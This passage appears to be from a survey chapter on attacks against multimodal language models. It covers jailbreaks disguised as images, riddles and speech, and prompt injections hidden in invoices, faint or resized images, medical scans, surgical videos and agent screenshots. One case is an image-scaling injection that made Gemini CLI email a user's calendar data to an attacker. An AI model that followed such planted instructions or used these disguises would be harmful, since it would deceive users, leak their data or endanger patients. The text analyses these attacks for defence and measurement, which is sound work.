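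They attribute a change in the success rate to a property only if no other measured property differs between the two images. If several differ, they attribute the change to those properties jointly and do not divide it among them.

The rule disqualified most of the comparisons, including some that had seemed to show large effects. In one early test on Gemma-3-4B, the success rate rose by 46 percentage points as the number of pictures in the grid went from one to twelve, but only the twelve-picture version contained the written request. When the researchers kept the written request in every version and varied only the number of different pictures around it, the success rate stayed at about 46 per cent.

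Five results passed a correction for multiple tests, but only one met the attribution rule. That result was on Qwen3-VL-8B, where the attack's success fell by 11.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.0) when the surrounding pictures showed scenes generated for other requests instead of scenes generated to match the request. The density, layout and origin of the pictures stayed the same.

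The replacement scenes usually came from a different category of harm, and the change in category might itself have made the model more cautious. The researchers therefore repeated the swap within each category, and success still fell by 8.9 points.

The swap had no significant effect on the other four models, and Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found a general mechanism. On Gemma, a difference in padding and borders coincided with a 19-point gap, larger than the effect that remained. A theory about distraction or relevance can't predict success rates well if the width of a white border matters this much.

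### The same disguise as pictures and as text

Researchers can separate the effect of a picture from the effect of a disguise only if they disguise the typed request too. Azulay and colleagues did this in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested six models on requests from HarmBench, using four kinds of disguise.

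The first method replaced the words of the request with a made-up code and gave the model the key. Two others left the harmful terms out of the typed request, and the model had to infer them from either a scene with one object replaced or an item, such as a book cover, with a word replaced. In the fourth, the missing terms were the answers to riddles.

Each table entry gives the success rate for the picture version, then for the text version, in per cent. For the first three disguises, a request counts as successful if at least one of five tries worked.

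| Model | Encoded request | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9 / 10.7 | 4.1 / 8.1 | 12.9 / 8.1 | 13.8 / 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2 / 5.7 | 11.5 / 16.9 | 14.4 / 16.9 | 13.2 / 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5 / 89.3 | 52.0 / 58.8 | 32.8 / 58.8 | 52.2 / 67.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5 / 15.1 | 45.6 / 19.0 | 48.6 / 19.0 | 6.3 / – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4 / 84.9 | 41.1 / 39.0 | 58.1 / 39.0 | 38.4 / 62.3 |
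| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2 / 86.8 | 35.6 / 29.5 | 51.5 / 29.5 | 29.6 / 51.6 |

The picture version worked better in 11 of the 23 comparisons and the text version in the other 12. Riddles worked better as text in all five models that received both versions. These results do not support a general claim that images are weaker than text, but some models have large gaps between the two versions for particular disguises.

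Claude Haiku 4.5 has the largest gap between pictures and text for encoded requests. The category results are consistent with a set of 159 requests, of which 65 succeeded as pictures and 17 as text. Cybercrime accounts for nearly half of the difference, with 24 successes as pictures and 2 as text. Misinformation requests succeeded equally often in both forms. On GPT-5.2, the rates of 8.2 and 5.7 per cent correspond to 13 and 9 requests, a difference that could be due to chance.

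The encoded requests also give the cleanest comparison, because the wording and the method were otherwise the same. In the text version of the two replacement disguises, a harmless word replaced the harmful one in each sentence. A sentence and a scene can contain different amounts of information about what is missing, so part of that gap may come from how easy each version was to work out.

The number of tries can change whether pictures or text succeed more often. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the replaced-object disguise succeeded in 28.1 per cent of cases as pictures and 35.6 per cent as text with one try, and in 41.1 and 39.0 per cent with five. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the replaced-word disguise succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases as pictures and 6.1 per cent as text with one try, and in 12.9 and 8.1 per cent with five. In both cases, the extra tries added little to the success rate for text and much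 more to the rate for pictures.

Extra tries also helped less than they would have if each try were independent. With one try, encoded pictures succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 15.1 per cent of cases. Five independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once in 56 per cent of cases, but the researchers measured 40.9 per cent. This is probably because the model consistently refuses some requests.

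The riddle rates are not comparable with the others, because a request counts as successful if any combination of its prepared riddles worked. With three riddles for each of up to four missing terms, a request could have up to 81 combinations. The picture and text versions followed the same rule, so the rule doesn't explain why text did better.

The new disguises did not always work better than older ones. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the older FigStep method had a success rate of 45.9 per cent with five tries, higher than any of the four new picture disguises. All six models predate the flagships of late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence of how those newer models behave.

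### Refusing a request and failing to understand it

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because it misunderstands the picture. Only refusals come from safety training. Azulay and colleagues recorded the two outcomes separately, and the table gives each as a percentage of all tries. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes misunderstandings and gives the share of the remaining replies that fully complied.

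| Model and disguise | Version | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied | Complied when not misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, encoded | Picture | 45.8 | 37.2 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| | Text | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, encoded | Picture | 20.3 | 12.8 | 5.3 | 61.6 | 70.6 |
| | Text | 33.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddle | Picture | 25.8 | 67.8 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
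| | Text | 37.9 | 37.1 | 2.8 | 22.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddle | Picture | 12.4 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 56.4 |
| | Text | 27.1 | 38.1 | 1.0 | 33.8 | 54.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost every encoded request in text but fewer than half of those in pictures. It also misunderstood more than a third of the pictures, which reduced the number of harmful requests that succeeded. The difference in refusals is therefore larger than the difference in success rates, which were 13.5 per cent for pictures and 3.9 per cent for text.

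Qwen3-VL-32B complied with encoded requests about equally often whether they came as pictures or as text. But it refused the pictures less often and misunderstood them more often, so the similar compliance rates don't show that its safety training covers both equally well.

Qwen3-VL-235B complied about twice as often with text riddles as with picture riddles because it misunderstood more of the picture riddles. When replies that misunderstood the riddle are excluded, the rates are nearly equal. Claude Haiku 4.5 also complied more often with text riddles, but misunderstanding explains only part of the difference, since the model was less likely to comply with picture riddles even when it understood them.

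The last column can't show what would happen if a model understood every picture, because the requests the model did understand may differ from the others, for example by being simpler.

Azulay and colleagues warn that these attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting images. That would happen if models kept refusing the same share of the requests they understand. But a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can deliberately refuse it, so better image understanding could also improve safety. Developers who see a low attack success rate should therefore check how many of the failed attacks the model refused.

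### Spoken requests

Plain harmful requests seem to succeed little more often when spoken than when typed on the stronger models. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that refusal rates for openly harmful requests stay high when the same requests are given as audio instead of text, and rise for Gemini models. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) tested five omni-models, which accept text, images and sound, and found that plain harmful requests rarely succeeded as either text or audio.

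Jailbreak techniques make attacks more successful, but text still has the advantage. In *The Alignment Curse*, text jailbreaks had the highest average success rate across the five models, well above audio attacks that also required access to the text input. An attacker who can enter text therefore has little reason to use audio against these models. For attackers who can only use audio, the paper recommends text jailbreaks converted to audio as the benchmark, because methods designed for audio are less effective.

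In *RedVox* (2026), several open models generally gave harmful replies more often when researchers added silence or noise to a typed request, and more often still when the request was spoken. Adding meaningless sound raised harmful replies by up to 20 per cent in Voxtral. This resembles the effect of a blank image on LLaVA and might likewise be caused by a shift in the model's activations. Qwen3-Omni was a partial exception, because only one of the added sounds raised its rate of harmful replies.

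The difference between audio and text prompts can also be small, and its direction can vary between open models. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi4 gave somewhat more toxic replies to audio prompts, while Qwen2 gave more toxic replies to the same prompts in text.

A transcript leaves out tone and background noise, which can also affect whether a reply is safe. *VoxSafeBench* includes requests whose safe answer depends on who is speaking, how they speak or what is happening around them. When researchers wrote this information into the transcript, the reference model responded safely to almost every item. Models that had to detect it from the audio did much worse on every kind of cue.

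Some of these models did not detect the cue, while others detected it but did not act on it. GPT-4o-Audio detected people talking in the background in 57.5 per cent of cases but adjusted its answer to protect privacy in only 8.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro detected them in 91.5 per cent and scored 94.3 per cent for acting on it, so the failure isn't inherent to audio models.

The most alarming figures for speech come from Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor. In October 2025 they converted harmful requests to synthetic speech and tested them on GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most categories, requests in unaltered speech almost never succeeded, but those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects succeeded 25 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-Audio and 19 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

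Simple acoustic changes that left the words intelligible raised the success rate on technical subjects to 74 per cent for GPT-4o-Audio and 75 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For general harmful requests, most of the altered recordings succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Because the weakness appears mainly in technical subjects, it may reflect the safety training for those subjects as well as the use of sound.

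The paper contrasts a 0 per cent success rate in text with about 75 per cent in audio. This comparison is uncontrolled because the typed and spoken requests went to different models. GPT-4o received the typed requests, while GPT-4o-Audio, a separate preview model, received the spoken ones. The two Gemini models had no typed baseline. A single language model, GPT-4.1, judged every reply.

The paper's discussion also describes Llama 4 as robust to audio and Gemini as resistant to image attacks, but the paper does not list either combination among its tests. The measured difference between unaltered and altered speech is more useful because both used the same set of requests and the same models. It suggests that the models' refusals depended partly on how a request sounded.

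### Video

Controlled measurements for video are scarce. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) tested two open models on 520 harmful requests, presented in several forms with matched content. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused over 90 per cent of requests made through a single modality. When requests combined text with an image or a video, its refusal rate fell to about 75 per cent, and that of MiniCPM-o-2.6 fell to about 50 per cent.

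The fall therefore came from combining modalities. The paper reports roughly the same figure for images and video, and gives no evidence that video is worse than a still image. Both models are small, so the rates are a poor guide to commercial systems.

Other papers on video report attack success rates that don't measure compliance with harmful requests. Mustakim, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead*, tested models as content moderators on 1,009 short videos. They left the videos unchanged and added misleading written descriptions, which made most of the models misjudge whether a video was appropriate in over 90 per cent of cases. Such errors can let harmful material onto a platform. Because the misleading material was text, the result is little evidence that models are easier to attack through video.

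*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) also counts wrong answers, but it varies how the misleading content is delivered. On one set of questions about what a video shows, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's chosen answer 58.69 per cent of the time when the content was typed, 50.34 per cent when it appeared as writing in the picture and 24.27 per cent when it was spoken. On another test, typed content worked best against Gemini 3.1 Pro and writing in the picture worked best against Gemini 3.7 Flash. The most vulnerable input type again varied by model, although these questions did not test refusal.

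### How judging affects the comparison

The judge can change a result by as much as the modality does. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave each reply a refusal score $r$ of 0 or 1, and rated how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it was from 1 to 5. The final score is

$$J = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A reply that does not refuse needs an average rating of at least 3 to reach the success threshold of 0.5, so a vague, unconvincing answer counts as a failed attack.

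Success rates from a second automatic judge typically differed from the first judge's by about 10 points, and by 18 points in one case. The swapped-scene effect on Qwen3-VL-8B had the same direction under both judges, but it was 11.9 points under the first and 20.8 under the second. Chen and colleagues therefore rely on an effect's direction rather than its exact size when it is close to 10 points.

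They also asked a person to label 250 replies. The person and the judge agreed on 80 per cent, which sounds high, but two labellers can agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.594, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the replies.

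*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a much higher kappa of 0.858 between its automatic judge and human labels for replies to harmful requests. Its judge was not necessarily better, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose many replies near the threshold, where disagreement is most likely, while the audio researchers sampled uniformly from each combination of attack and defence.

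Azulay and colleagues used three judges, took a majority vote, and gave unresolved cases the lower score. All three judges agreed on 84.3 per cent of 3,975 replies. Two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested, so they sometimes judged their own replies.

A judge's errors matter less for $\Delta$ if they affect pictures and text equally, because they then partly cancel. The most common disagreement between judges in this study, at 35.4 per cent of the total, was over whether a reply was a misunderstanding or full compliance. For encoded requests and riddles, pictures produced far more misunderstandings than text, so errors of this kind may affect pictures more and distort the difference between the two.

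Sometimes the model never produces a reply for a judge to assess. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a composite filled with visual noise never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the same composite with unrelated photographs succeeded 32 per cent of the time. According to the logs, the provider's interface had returned an error or an empty response to all 313 noise requests, and the researchers' software had recorded each one as "I'm sorry."

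The interface blocked the attack, so a user of that service would have been safe from it. But the rate of zero does not show whether Claude itself would have refused. The interface also blocked 41.5 per cent of the requests with matching scenes and 4.2 per cent of those with unrelated photographs, so the differences between Claude's rates may also come from the interface rather than the model.

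## Instructions hidden in images, documents and screens

Unlike a user who puts a harmful request into a picture, the victim of a prompt injection may not know what the image or document contains. For example, the supplier's instruction to report a different bank account could be in small print at the bottom of the invoice, addressed to any AI assistant that reads the page.

With the hidden line, the visible account number stays correct and only the summary is wrong. If a fraudster printed the false number on the invoice instead, anyone who compared it with an earlier invoice might notice.

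### Why the model can't reliably separate data from instructions

The formula $p(y \mid s, u, d)$ has separate terms for the developer's instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and the material to process $d$, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the developer and the user priority. The model learns from examples how much weight to give those markers, just as it learns to refuse harmful requests. Nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in $d$ from affecting the reply as a command would.

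Database software has a much better answer to a similar problem. A program can send the database a command and the customer's data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent, because they process commands and data in the same way.

Even a perfect record of where each token came from wouldn't solve the problem. Image tokens occupy known positions in the sequence, so a system can always identify them, but their source doesn't determine whether the assistant should follow the instructions they contain. The assistant should ignore the instructions in the invoice, but it should follow those in a manager's handwritten note if the clerk photographs the note and asks it to do what the note says. The model has to infer from context whose instructions to follow, and an attacker can write text that makes the wrong answer look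 plausible.

Hidden instructions are harder to catch in images mainly because a filter that scans text can't detect words that exist only as pixels, and a person may not notice them either. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, warns of instructions hidden in images that accompany harmless text. A company can run text recognition on every image before passing it to the model, but this helps only if the recognition software and the model read the same words.

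### Words that outweigh the picture

Words in an image can mislead a model even when they aren't instructions. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed CLIP a Granny Smith apple and asked it to choose among several labels. CLIP gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6 per cent and "iPod" 0.4 per cent. When they stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" handwritten on it to the apple, the probability of "iPod" rose to 99.7 per cent and that of "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1 per cent. They called this a typographic attack.

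CLIP's training objective helps explain the result. Captions on the web often repeat words that are visible in the picture, such as a brand name or a shop sign, so training rewards an encoder that can read. When CLIP labels an image $u$, the odds between two labels with vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(u\cdot v_1 - u\cdot v_2)/\tau}$$

For the apple, the odds went from about 214 to 1 in favour of "Granny Smith" to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of "iPod". Because CLIP's temperature $\tau$ is about 0.01, a change of only about 0.12 in the difference between the two dot products produces that swing.

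A modern vision-language model would probably describe the picture correctly, as an apple with a paper label. It reads text better than CLIP, which could only match the word to a label, and this helps it avoid this kind of confusion. But it can also understand a whole sentence addressed to it and, when used as an assistant, carry out the instructions.

A false statement and a planted instruction therefore exploit different weaknesses. A label reading "iPod" works if the model treats it as accurate, while the attack that tells the assistant to change an account number depends on the model following instructions it finds in an image. Training a model to ignore such instructions might stop the second attack without preventing the first. Developers also can't train it to treat all text in images as false, because the clerk needs it to rely on the printed total.

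The problem extends to models that produce pictures. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of images with added words and used it to test image-to-image generators as well as vision-language models, including open and closed systems.

### Text that people overlook

In October 2023, soon after ChatGPT began accepting images, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted a picture that looked like a blank white square. It contained off-white text telling the model not to describe the text and to mention a sale at a cosmetics shop instead. When he asked ChatGPT what the picture showed, it replied that it did not know and advertised the sale.

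Faint text in an image can carry instructions that a person misses but a model reads. A person sees the image on a screen, where glare and limited contrast can hide a slight difference in shade, while the encoder receives exact colour values that include the difference. The model may still fail to read the text, because resizing may blur the letters and training may not have taught the encoder to preserve such slight contrasts.

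Documents can also contain hidden instructions. Some systems give the model both the text extracted from a PDF and an image of each page, so white letters on a white page reach it as ordinary characters. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions of this kind in 17 research preprints, telling AI tools to review the papers favourably. Apparently the papers' own authors, with no special technical skill, had inserted them to influence reviewers who handed their reading to a chatbot.

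A more skilled attacker can avoid words by computing pixel changes that act as an instruction. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports using such changes to control the sentiment and point of view of a model's answers.

### Text that appears only after resizing

The most deceptive method uses the software that shrinks an image before the encoder receives it. Reducing the clerk's photograph from 3,024 pixels wide to LLaVA-1.5's 336 leaves one pixel for each 9 by 9 block of the original. The software sets how much each original pixel counts towards the new one.

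The simplest method, called nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 80. Bicubic resizing, a common alternative, calculates each new pixel from a 4 by 4 group of original pixels. If the new pixel falls exactly in the middle of that group, one widely used version gives the 16 pixels these weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.009 & -0.056 & -0.056 & 0.009 \\ -0.056 & 0.353 & 0.353 & -0.056 \\ -0.056 & 0.353 & 0.353 & -0.056 \\ 0.009 & -0.056 & -0.056 & 0.009 \end{pmatrix}$$

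The weights add up to 1, but the four in the middle add up to about 1.41 and the other twelve to −0.41. Suppose the four middle pixels have a brightness of 100 and the others 200. A plain average of the group is

$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 12 \times 200}{16} = 175$$

whereas the weighted sum is

$$1.41 \times 100 - 0.41 \times 200 \approx 59$$

Someone looking at the full-size image from a normal distance would see roughly the average, a light grey, but the model would receive a dark pixel. An attacker who controls many such groups can make the small image differ from the large one in ways that form letters.

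This depends on the software computing each new pixel mostly from a few original ones. In the ninefold reduction, each new pixel replaces 81 original ones, so a method that reads only 16 of them ignores the other 65. Some libraries reduce the problem with anti-aliasing, which spreads the weight over more of the original pixels.

Researchers had previously used image scaling to attack older computer-vision systems, which required pictures of a fixed size. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes such attacks on AI products then in use. The security company's researchers first submitted test patterns and examined the resulting distortions to identify each product's resizing method, because an image built for one method may not work with another.

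In their most serious demonstration, they connected Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant from Google, to Zapier, a service that links online applications. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but the shrunken version contained an instruction. The assistant followed it and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

The resizing attack delivered the instruction, and the Zapier connection's default configuration let it do damage by allowing the assistant to use Zapier's tools without asking the user to confirm. A confirmation step would have given the user a chance to notice an unexpected email.

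Trail of Bits also succeeded against Gemini's web interface, its API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the reduced one, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image. The report gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the attack is or which product resists it best.

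The researchers recommend limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, if shrinking is unavoidable, showing users exactly what the model receives. A preview would reveal text that appears only after resizing, but it would help little with text that is faint at both sizes. The weakness may extend beyond images. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a later talk on the attack, lists audio transformations among the other processing steps that can carry an injection.

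For the clerk, a scanned invoice attached to an email is a more dangerous input than the same invoice on paper, photographed with a phone. Ordinary small print survives printing and photography, and slightly faint print may too, but the resizing attack, like other computed pixel changes, would almost certainly not survive a phone camera.

### Measured harm in medical images

Hospitals receive many of their images from outside, which gives attackers opportunities to alter them. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether an added instruction could make a model overlook cancer. They used images of confirmed malignant lesions from 18 patients, three for each of six image types, including CT scans, ultrasound and photographs of skin.

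The researchers asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template. The injected instruction was to name the organ but report that it looked healthy. They delivered the instruction as typed text, as writing in the image, or as writing in an earlier image in the same conversation. They also varied the size and contrast of the writing and repeated each test three times. A doctor assessed the replies. The table gives the lesion-miss rate, the percentage of replies that failed to report the lesion.

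| Model | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

These models missed many lesions even without an attack, so the first column matters as much as the second. The attack had the clearest effect on GPT-4o, which went from missing about one lesion in five to nearly nine in ten. The researchers counted a reply as harmless if it mentioned ignoring the lesion as instructed, because a doctor reading it would realise something was wrong.

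The rates in the second column combine all three ways of delivering the instruction, so they don't isolate the effect of images. Typed instructions and instructions written in the image were both harmful in almost all cases, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions written in an earlier image did less harm overall. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that safeguards may catch the instruction more easily once the model has written it out in its reply.

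GPT-4o and Reka Core were about as vulnerable to text hidden in faint or tiny writing as to plain text. The Claude models were less vulnerable to faint text than to plain text, with the miss rate falling from 69 to 14 per cent for Claude 3 and from 58 to 33 per cent for Claude 3.5. Claude 3's 14 per cent is below its ordinary miss rate, which suggests that it often couldn't read the faint text or didn't act on it.

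The researchers also tested three defences: reminding the models to follow high ethical standards, having a second copy of the model check the first reply, and combining the two. Only the ethical reminder to Claude 3.5 clearly helped, reducing successful injections from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent. A second copy is a weak safeguard when it sees the same image and is just as likely to follow the instructions hidden in it.

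The study has only 18 patients, and because every image contained a lesion, it couldn't measure whether an injection would make a model report cancer in a healthy patient. The models also date from 2024. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026) addresses the first gap and uses somewhat newer models, though not the current ones. It tested the models on 100 short videos of operations and endoscopies, with tasks that included detecting bleeding, finding polyps and spotting a sponge left in the patient. The researchers added misleading text either to the typed prompt or to the video, for different lengths of time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

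| Model | No injection | Typed | In video, early | In video, late | In video, part of the time | In video throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 71 | 73 | 54 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 61 | 57 | 29 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 44 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 39 | 59 | 26 | 16 |

Text that stayed on screen throughout did about as much damage as typed text. It was slightly more effective against two of the models and slightly less effective against the other two, so this study gives no reason to think that attacks through video are generally weaker than attacks through typed text. Text that appeared only briefly did less damage but still had an effect. Text near the start of the video lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 31 percentage points, while text near the end lowered it by only 11, which may mean that the model gives more weight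 to early frames.

The researchers examined bleeding more closely using ten videos that showed it and ten that did not. False text saying there was no bleeding reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the first group from 100 to 77 per cent. False text saying there was bleeding reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the second group from 70 to 3 per cent. Like the label on the apple, these messages contain a false claim but no instruction.

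Disguising the message as ordinary device information on the surgeon's screen made it less effective against three of the models. The disguised and obvious versions were equally effective against o4-mini-high, which was 50 per cent accurate with each. Each group had only ten videos, so small differences between conditions mean little.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The false text made these intermediate answers worse too, and they conclude that injections disrupt perception rather than only overriding the final decision. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the intermediate answers are also generated text, and the false message may have changed how the models described the blood without changing how they perceived it. Telling the two explanations apart would require looking at the models'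 activations.

Asking for these steps didn't reliably protect the models. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42 to 67 per cent but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50 to 37. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output sometimes included a warning that text in the video didn't match the footage, which would be more useful to a surgeon than a correct answer without a warning.

Both studies assume that the attacker can alter images on their way to the model, for example through a malicious browser extension or a compromised connection to the camera. An attacker with this access could also do other damage. The studies measure what happens once an attacker has this access, and provide little evidence of how often attackers gain it.

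### Agents that act on screenshots

A wrong summary does no harm until someone acts on it, so the clerk has a chance to notice the error. A computer-use agent removes much of that chance because it acts on its own. It takes a screenshot, chooses and performs an action, such as a click or a typed word, and takes another screenshot to see the result. Anything visible on the screen can enter the model's input, including advertisements, messages from strangers and documents opened along the way. The user typically chooses the task but not the individual pages.

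If the clerk asks such an agent to pay the invoice, the hidden line can misdirect the payment without deceiving the clerk, by making the agent type the wrong account number into the bank's form. A long task also gives attackers more openings, because one hostile page among dozens may be enough.

In 2024 Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang added pop-up windows that a person would normally recognise and ignore to two standard test environments for agents. The agents clicked on the pop-ups 86 per cent of the time on average and completed far fewer of their tasks. Telling them to ignore pop-ups did little. The 86 per cent figure measures how easily the agents were distracted from their tasks, but an attacker wouldn't necessarily gain anything from a click.

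VPI-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer to measuring harm. Its 306 cases place instructions in the visible content of web pages and test whether the agent attempts or completes the attacker's task. On some platforms, the attacks deceived agents with control of a whole computer up to 51 per cent of the time, and agents confined to a browser up to 100 per cent of the time. These are the highest rates for particular combinations of agent and platform, and averages would be lower.

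Developers also publish their own figures. When OpenAI released its browser agent Operator in January 2025, it reported that 62 per cent of injections in 31 scenarios succeeded without protective measures and 23 per cent succeeded against the final model. Anthropic tested Claude's browser extension on 123 cases in August 2025 and reported that the success rate fell from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent after it added new protections. The companies used different attacks, so the lower figure doesn't show that Claude was safer than Operator.

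Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the success of injections depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, no injection succeeded in 200 attempts. Success rates were much higher when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning.

| Safeguards | One attempt (%) | At least one success in 200 attempts (%) |
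|---|---|---|
| Off | 17.8 | 78.6 |
| On | – | 57.1 |

If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 17.8 per cent would make at least one success in 200 almost certain. The measured rate of 78.6 per cent suggests that some attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them. An attacker who can post the same trap on many pages can still tolerate many failures. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so these rates may not apply to its current agents.

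None of these developer figures measures images alone. Browser agents often read the text and code behind a web page along with a screenshot, and an attacker can hide instructions in either. The difference in results between coding and screen control can't be attributed to images, because the tasks and available actions also differ.

Security companies regularly announce new variants. In July 2026 DeepKeep, which sells protection for AI systems, publicised an attack it calls InkJect. According to IT-Online, the company claims that instructions hidden in images made models carry out unauthorised actions without any sign to the user. It named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the affected models.

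The earlier demonstrations make the claim plausible, and if true, it would mean that such attacks also work on models from late 2025 and 2026. But DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem, and a list of affected models doesn't show how often the attack works or what tools the models controlled. The company also calls InkJect a "new class" of vulnerability, which is doubtful based on that description, since Goodside's blank square already contained hidden instructions.

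### Why so few incidents are on record

The public record contains few injections, although the laboratory results suggest they should be common. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, again ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of security experts contributed to the list, and for the first time the project tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents.

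OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers more than instructions hidden in files. As summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it includes any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The input can come from a legitimate user, so the definition also covers many jailbreaks. Even with this broad definition, prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone.

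ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automatic classifiers then found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The final ranking weighted the experts' vote at 75 per cent and the incident data at 25 per cent, which kept prompt injection in first place.

The new entry now also covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and injections that persist in an agent's memory, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells security testing. OWASP itself describes the attack surface as "everywhere a model reads untrusted input". With a persistent injection, the clerk's assistant could save the false account as the supplier's new details and repeat them the next month when it read an honest invoice.

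OWASP explains the low count as a result of successful defence. In the passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, it argues that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer attacks get through to a public database. The explanation is reasonable, but the count can't confirm it. The number of recorded incidents $R$ depends on the number of attempts $N$, the share that succeed $q$, and the share of successes that someone notices, reports and classifies correctly $r$:

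$$R = N \times q \times r$$

The database shows only $R$, and very different situations can produce the same value. The numbers below are invented.

| | Strong defences | Poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 2,000 |
| Share recorded | 50% | 0.5% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 10 |

$r$ is probably low. The clerk whose payment was misdirected would probably suspect a typing mistake or a hacked email account before faint text in a photograph. The company may not have kept the image, and any copy it kept may look harmless at full size. Vulnerability databases also record flaws in products, so one entry can represent one attack or thousands. An injection that leaks customer data might be recorded as sensitive information disclosure, the second risk on OWASP's list, because people noticed the leak.

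There may also have been few attempts. Criminals already have easier ways to redirect a payment, such as sending a false invoice to a person, and until recently few assistants could move money. In that case, the small count would reflect the low risk of the past few years and be a poor guide to what will happen as more companies give agents access to payments.

The claim that defences explain the low number of recorded attacks is weakest for images. Invicti describes hidden instructions in images, audio and video as a "mostly undefended" route, yet treats the low number as a sign that defences work. Both could be true if most defences and most recorded attacks involve text, but then defences can't explain why few image attacks are on record. More likely, attackers rarely need images when typed text works about as well, or victims don't recognise the attacks.

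We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the risk is low or many attacks go unnoticed. It would help if providers published how many injections their systems block, which would show how often attackers try. They could also re-examine a random sample of the files their assistants have already processed, with the images at the size the model received, to estimate how many attacks nobody noticed.

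## Errors that arise when a model combines text and images

An assistant can report the wrong total even if nobody has tampered with the invoice. The model may describe a stamp that is not on the page, or answer based on what invoices usually contain rather than what this one shows. If the email and the invoice give different totals, it may report the wrong one without mentioning the other. Researchers study these failures with ordinary images, or with images they have edited to test whether the model's answers depend on what the image shows.

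### Describing what is not there

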